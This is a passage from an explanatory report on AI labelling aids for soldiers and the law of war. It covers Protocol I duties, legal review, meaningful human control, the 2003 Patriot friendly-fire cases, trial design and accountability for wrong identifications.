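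The effect on systems that advise soldiers will depend largely on what the final text requires of the person who approves an attack. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". If that came to mean that an operator must have enough time and information to judge each target, armies might have to redesign displays that show a label and an approval button but no image. Turkey wants a looser reading. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The expert group may not settle this before the end of 2028, and the US Army could have ordered its new headsets in large numbers by then.

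## The law of war and responsibility for a wrong identification

The law of war already governs a soldier who fires because of a machine's label, whatever the talks in Geneva produce, and it places its duties on people. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that a human must decide whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision.

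### What a soldier has to establish

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional *Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Duty | Articles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51 | Attack only fighters, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting |
| Presumption of civilian status | 50, 52 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian and a house or school as civilian |
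| Protection of those out of the fight | 40, 41 | Spare anyone who clearly surrenders or is too badly hurt to defend himself, unless he fights on or tries to escape |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precautions | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and stop if it turns out to be protected |
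| Legal review | 36 | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether its use would be unlawful |

Suppose the headset labels the man behind the garden wall "armed". Where few people are armed, only about a third of such labels from the hypothetical detector described earlier would be correct. The label alone leaves obvious doubt, so the squad leader would have to treat the man as a civilian. Where weapons are common, most of the labels would be correct, but an armed man may still be a civilian.

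The Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to the common view of certainty as a fixed threshold, partly because armed forces don't choose targets that way. A soldier under fire from a window usually has to act on less information than one watching a quiet street from cover. Engineers therefore can't build the legal test into a device by setting a fixed confidence score.

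Article 41 protects people whom a soldier recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering or incapacitated. Fusion software could get in the way, because it builds up confidence over time and may treat "armed" as a lasting fact about a person. Say a track gives a 99 percent probability that a man is armed, which is odds of 99 to 1, and he then drops his rifle. Each time the second sensor in the earlier fusion example looks and doesn't flag him, the odds fall to about 0.22 of what they were. After three looks they are

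99 × 0.22³ ≈ 1.1,

so the display would still put the chance that he is armed at slightly more than 50 percent. A soldier who can see his empty hands has to disregard it. In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians and to wounded or surrendering fighters. A soldier who makes the final decision can reduce that risk, provided she looks at the person as well as the label.

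Article 57, as quoted by Queguiner, imposes a duty to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. What counts as feasible is often controversial, and the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the considerations. New equipment can make more precautions feasible. For example, soldiers may have no safe way to look behind a wall themselves, but if they have a drone overhead, they can often send it lower to check. Their leader would then need a good reason not to do so.

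These rules protect civilians and enemy fighters who have surrendered, been captured, or become too wounded or sick to fight. They do little to protect soldiers from being shot by mistake by their own side. Armies mostly handle those cases through military law and safety investigations.

### Which states have accepted the Protocol

The United Nations counted 174 states parties to Protocol I in June 2024, including Ukraine, Russia, Britain and Germany. An encyclopedia article, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, gives 175 a year later. It adds that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified the treaty, and that Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. The treaty itself therefore doesn't bind the United States or Israel, the countries that IVAS, Lattice and SMASH come from.

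Both must still follow customary law, the rules that states accept as binding through their general practice. Custom includes the core duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, spare those who surrender and take feasible precautions. Custom also covers most civil wars, to which Protocol I generally doesn't apply. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. Until 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual stated that custom contained no such presumption. Under a revision that year, commanders are to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

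### Legal review of new equipment

Article 36 applies to a new "means or method of warfare" as well as to weapons. The ICRC reads this as covering AI inside a weapon and AI that influences how forces use weapons, and says states should review any decision-making software that affects the use of weapons. On that view, a headset that labels people would need a legal review, even if it falls outside Directive 3000.09.

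Lawyers would rarely have grounds to ban such a headset, since soldiers could use it lawfully in many situations. The lawyers could set conditions, such as forbidding soldiers to fire based on a label alone or requiring the army to test the software in towns before using it there. Article 36 sets no limit on error rates. It also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell what conditions the lawyers imposed.

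Even a small update to a headset, such as a lower threshold for labelling someone "armed", could undermine the basis on which lawyers approved it, and an army might not think the change important enough to ask them again.

### When approving a suggestion amounts to control

Defenders of these devices often argue that a soldier remains in control because she approves each suggestion. The term "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of the law of war, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The same paper bases moral responsibility on rational control over the process that leads to an action. To have that control, a soldier with a headset must at least be able to see the evidence, have time to check it, be free to reject the suggestion, and know how often the software is wrong.

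A soldier can see the evidence for a label when the target is in view, for example by looking at the hands of a man at a checkpoint. If the label comes from a drone on the far side of a wall, she can see the evidence only if her device also shows her the image. Even the image may mislead her if fusion software has swapped the tracks of two men, because she may be looking at a clear picture of a rifle that the other man was carrying. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) warns that AI agents can displace human judgement from earlier steps such as data fusion.

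Whether she has time depends largely on whether the squad can wait under cover. With the example thermal camera, waiting about 43 seconds for a walking man to come from 120 metres to 60 raises the chance of identifying him from 50 to about 94 percent. A hidden patrol can often wait that long, but a patrol caught in the open or a soldier with an attack drone four seconds away can't. The number of labels also matters, because if each check takes 8 seconds, she can make at most seven a minute, even if she does nothing else.

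A headset can't fire a weapon, so in principle the soldier wearing it can always reject a label. She is freest to do so when her orders treat the label as a reason to look and she can hold fire without endangering anyone. Her unit can take much of that freedom away. Approval becomes the easy choice if her commander asks her to explain every rejection but never an approval, or if a comrade has died because someone rejected a correct label. The ICRC warns that a person who attacks solely on the software's output acts as a "human rubber stamp", and notes that automation bias is especially strong under pressure.

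A soldier can know how often the software is wrong only if someone has tested the current version in a similar place, with a similar mix of people, and told her the result. For most infantry devices, no such figures are public. Experience with the device is a poor substitute for testing. If a squad checks 20 labels and finds them all correct, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is still about 14 percent. The squad will also rarely find out whether a man the software left unmarked had a weapon.

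An army could measure control directly by inserting wrong labels into training exercises and counting how many of them soldiers reject. If the software flags 100 people as armed and only 32 are, two soldiers could both approve all 32 but differ in how many wrong flags they reject. One who rejects 80 percent of the wrong flags approves about 14 unarmed people. One who rejects 20 percent approves about 54, and so does little to prevent mistakes.

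### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It is far larger than anything a squad carries, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq its crews, like the squad leader at the garden wall, had to judge objects they couldn't see. MIT Technology Review reports that they saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. American crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

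In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen indicated a missile coming directly at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

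The crew had few ways to check the computer's classification. They sent the aircraft an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without the aircrew being warned. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

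The missing reply made the aircraft look hostile, just as a missing blue symbol on a map can make a soldier look hostile, although a fault can also prevent a reply. The computer's criteria made the mistake more likely because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this went wrong. In April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor found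 a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

The standby order had added a human decision, but the officer who made that decision did not know or had forgotten what it would trigger. A soldier operating a remote gun mount could make the same mistake if it is unclear what "authorise" does.

Crews also had little reason to doubt the computer, because they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had revealed classification errors, but that these findings were never incorporated into the crews' training or tactics. The crews clearly lacked two of the four conditions for control, since they couldn't see the evidence and didn't know how often the software was wrong. A minute gave them enough time to press a button, but not to get the missing information.

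The software's mistakes were rare relative to the number of coalition flights. *Patriot System Performance* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports 41,000 of these flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged. The two wrong shoot-downs amount to one for every 20,500 flights. But they made up two of only 11 American engagements, or 18 percent, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. With so few engagements, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

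The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, better sharing of the air picture and safe corridors for returning aircraft. British recommendations included an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army later trained crews on similar incidents and taught them to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and finds that an organisation's training and policies affect how much its people rely on automation. This suggests that the same headset software could be much safer in one army unit than in another.

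### The case for better sensing

Soldiers without recognition software also shoot the wrong people. At Gardony and colleagues' simulated checkpoint, soldiers under time pressure misjudged about 27 percent of the men in unblended camouflage patterns. During the 2003 invasion, a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry. It can watch the street behind a soldier while she watches the one in front, and a drone can make the dangerous approach in her place, which may let her wait instead of shooting first.

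The Patriot record also supports this case. The British inquiry thought that a better view of the wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. That view would have required more machine-collected information and better sharing of it. Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the crews from firing without its specific permission. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask, and he attributed the absence of further missiles to luck.

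The ICRC accepts that careful use of AI could help soldiers obey the law. It suggests software that tracks civilians and warns troops of their presence, or recognises protective emblems such as the red cross. The ICRC's 2025 submission made 16 preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems, according to its *AI in Military Decision Making*. But the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* is more critical of the results so far, stating that these technologies often increase the risks to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the group's own research on the automated tools, some using AI, that Israel has used in Gaza. Such investigations can show how a tool contributes to harm, but not what the same soldiers would have done without it.

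To find out for infantry, testers would have to send the same squads through matched scenes under three conditions: without a drone, with the drone's pictures alone, and with pictures and labels. The pictures-only condition is needed because much of the benefit may come from seeing behind the wall rather than from the labels. Most people in the scenes would be civilians or comrades, some would surrender or lie wounded, and some labels would be wrong. Testers would count shots at each kind of protected person. They would also count the real threats that soldiers missed, because otherwise a squad that never fired would get a perfect score.

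Such a trial has to be large. Suppose soldiers without labels wrongly shoot in 2 percent of their encounters with protected people, and labels halve this to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

encounters, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That gives roughly 2,300, or 23 for each of 100 soldiers. The true requirement would be somewhat higher because one soldier's decisions resemble each other. A simulator could handle those numbers.

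Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for infantry. The closest is the experiment by Dobos and colleagues, in which labels did not detectably change trainee officers' decisions to fire. That result doesn't support the claim that labels spare civilians, but the target was always in view, so the experiment didn't test targets out of view, where a drone should help most.

### Who could answer for a wrong shot

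Suppose the man behind the wall is a farmer carrying a rake. When he comes out, the headset still labels him "armed", and the squad leader shoots him. Several people and institutions might have to answer for his death.

| Who | Possible grounds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | She fired despite doubt, or skipped a check she could have made | An honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a crime |
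| Commander | He allowed use of a device he knew was unreliable there, or failed to prevent violations (Articles 86 and 87) | Investigators must show what he knew or had reason to know |
| Tester | He approved the software for conditions the tests did not cover | He usually faces only internal discipline |
| Supplier | It hid a defect or misstated the error rate | US law often shields suppliers that built to government-approved specifications and disclosed known dangers |
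| State | It is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation (Article 91) | The shot must have broken the law |

Some philosophers argue that AI can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame for a harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) traces the term to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The argument assumes that blame is fair only if a person could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The squad leader couldn't tell that the label was wrong. The developer couldn't foresee how the network would classify that rake in that light, and the commander relied on software that had passed its tests. If each of them acted reasonably, then on this argument nobody deserves blame for the farmer's death, even though all three contributed to it.

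One reply is that people can foresee the kind of error even if they can't foresee the particular case. A commander who knows that two in three "armed" labels will be wrong in a quiet town, and still issues headsets that give soldiers no way to check, has knowingly accepted that risk. This reply is convincing where somebody has measured the error rate, but it also means an army could benefit from not measuring it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract. The military and Congress would then know where a system is likely to fail, and neither the supplier nor the tester could easily plead ignorance later.

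Another reply is that governments have already settled part of the question. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible. Compensation from the state avoids that problem because the farmer's family wouldn't have to prove any individual guilty. But Article 91 applies only to violations, so if the mistake was reasonable, the family may have to depend on a voluntary payment.

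A gap in responsibility therefore remains when everyone took reasonable care. Ordinary weapons produce such cases too, but AI may produce more because it spreads one decision among more people. Blame can also fall unfairly on whoever acted last. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. His 2007 report traced the crews' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. A squad leader who shoots the farmer could be blamed in the same way if investigators examine her decision but not the software.

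### What records would add

The British inquiry used the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel to conclude that the IFF had a fault and that the navigator had not switched it off. However, the Defense Science Board found that investigators of the friendly-fire incidents often had too little data to establish exact causes.

Accounts of why the F/A-18 was shot down still differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the military found that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, the missile track was false from the start, and the crew may never have known that the aircraft was there. This difference matters for prevention because better aircraft classification would not remove a false track created by interference.

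To investigate the farmer's case, investigators would need the drone's original image, the label and score, the threshold in use, the position and time of each report, and a copy of what the headset displayed. They would also need the exact software version, because a routine update might already have replaced the one that made the error. They could then run that version on the same image. If it again labelled the rake a weapon, they could find and warn other units using that version, and test whether a newer one makes the same mistake. If the original label belonged to a different man, they would instead examine the fusion software or the headset's position data.

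Records of ordinary use would also help. If devices stored which labels soldiers rejected and what the soldiers later found, an army could estimate the error rate in that town and tell its squads. But if soldiers feared that the army would punish them for rejecting labels, they might approve more.

Recordings miss what a soldier saw or heard away from the camera, and an investigator who knows the outcome can pause an image that the squad leader saw for half a second. To reduce hindsight bias, investigators could show the recording at normal speed to other soldiers who don't know what happened, mixed with recordings in which the label was correct. If most of them would also have fired, that would weaken the case against the squad leader and strengthen the case for examining the device. An army would need to secure access to old software versions in its contracts, because a supplier facing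 blame for a death has little reason to help investigators rerun them.
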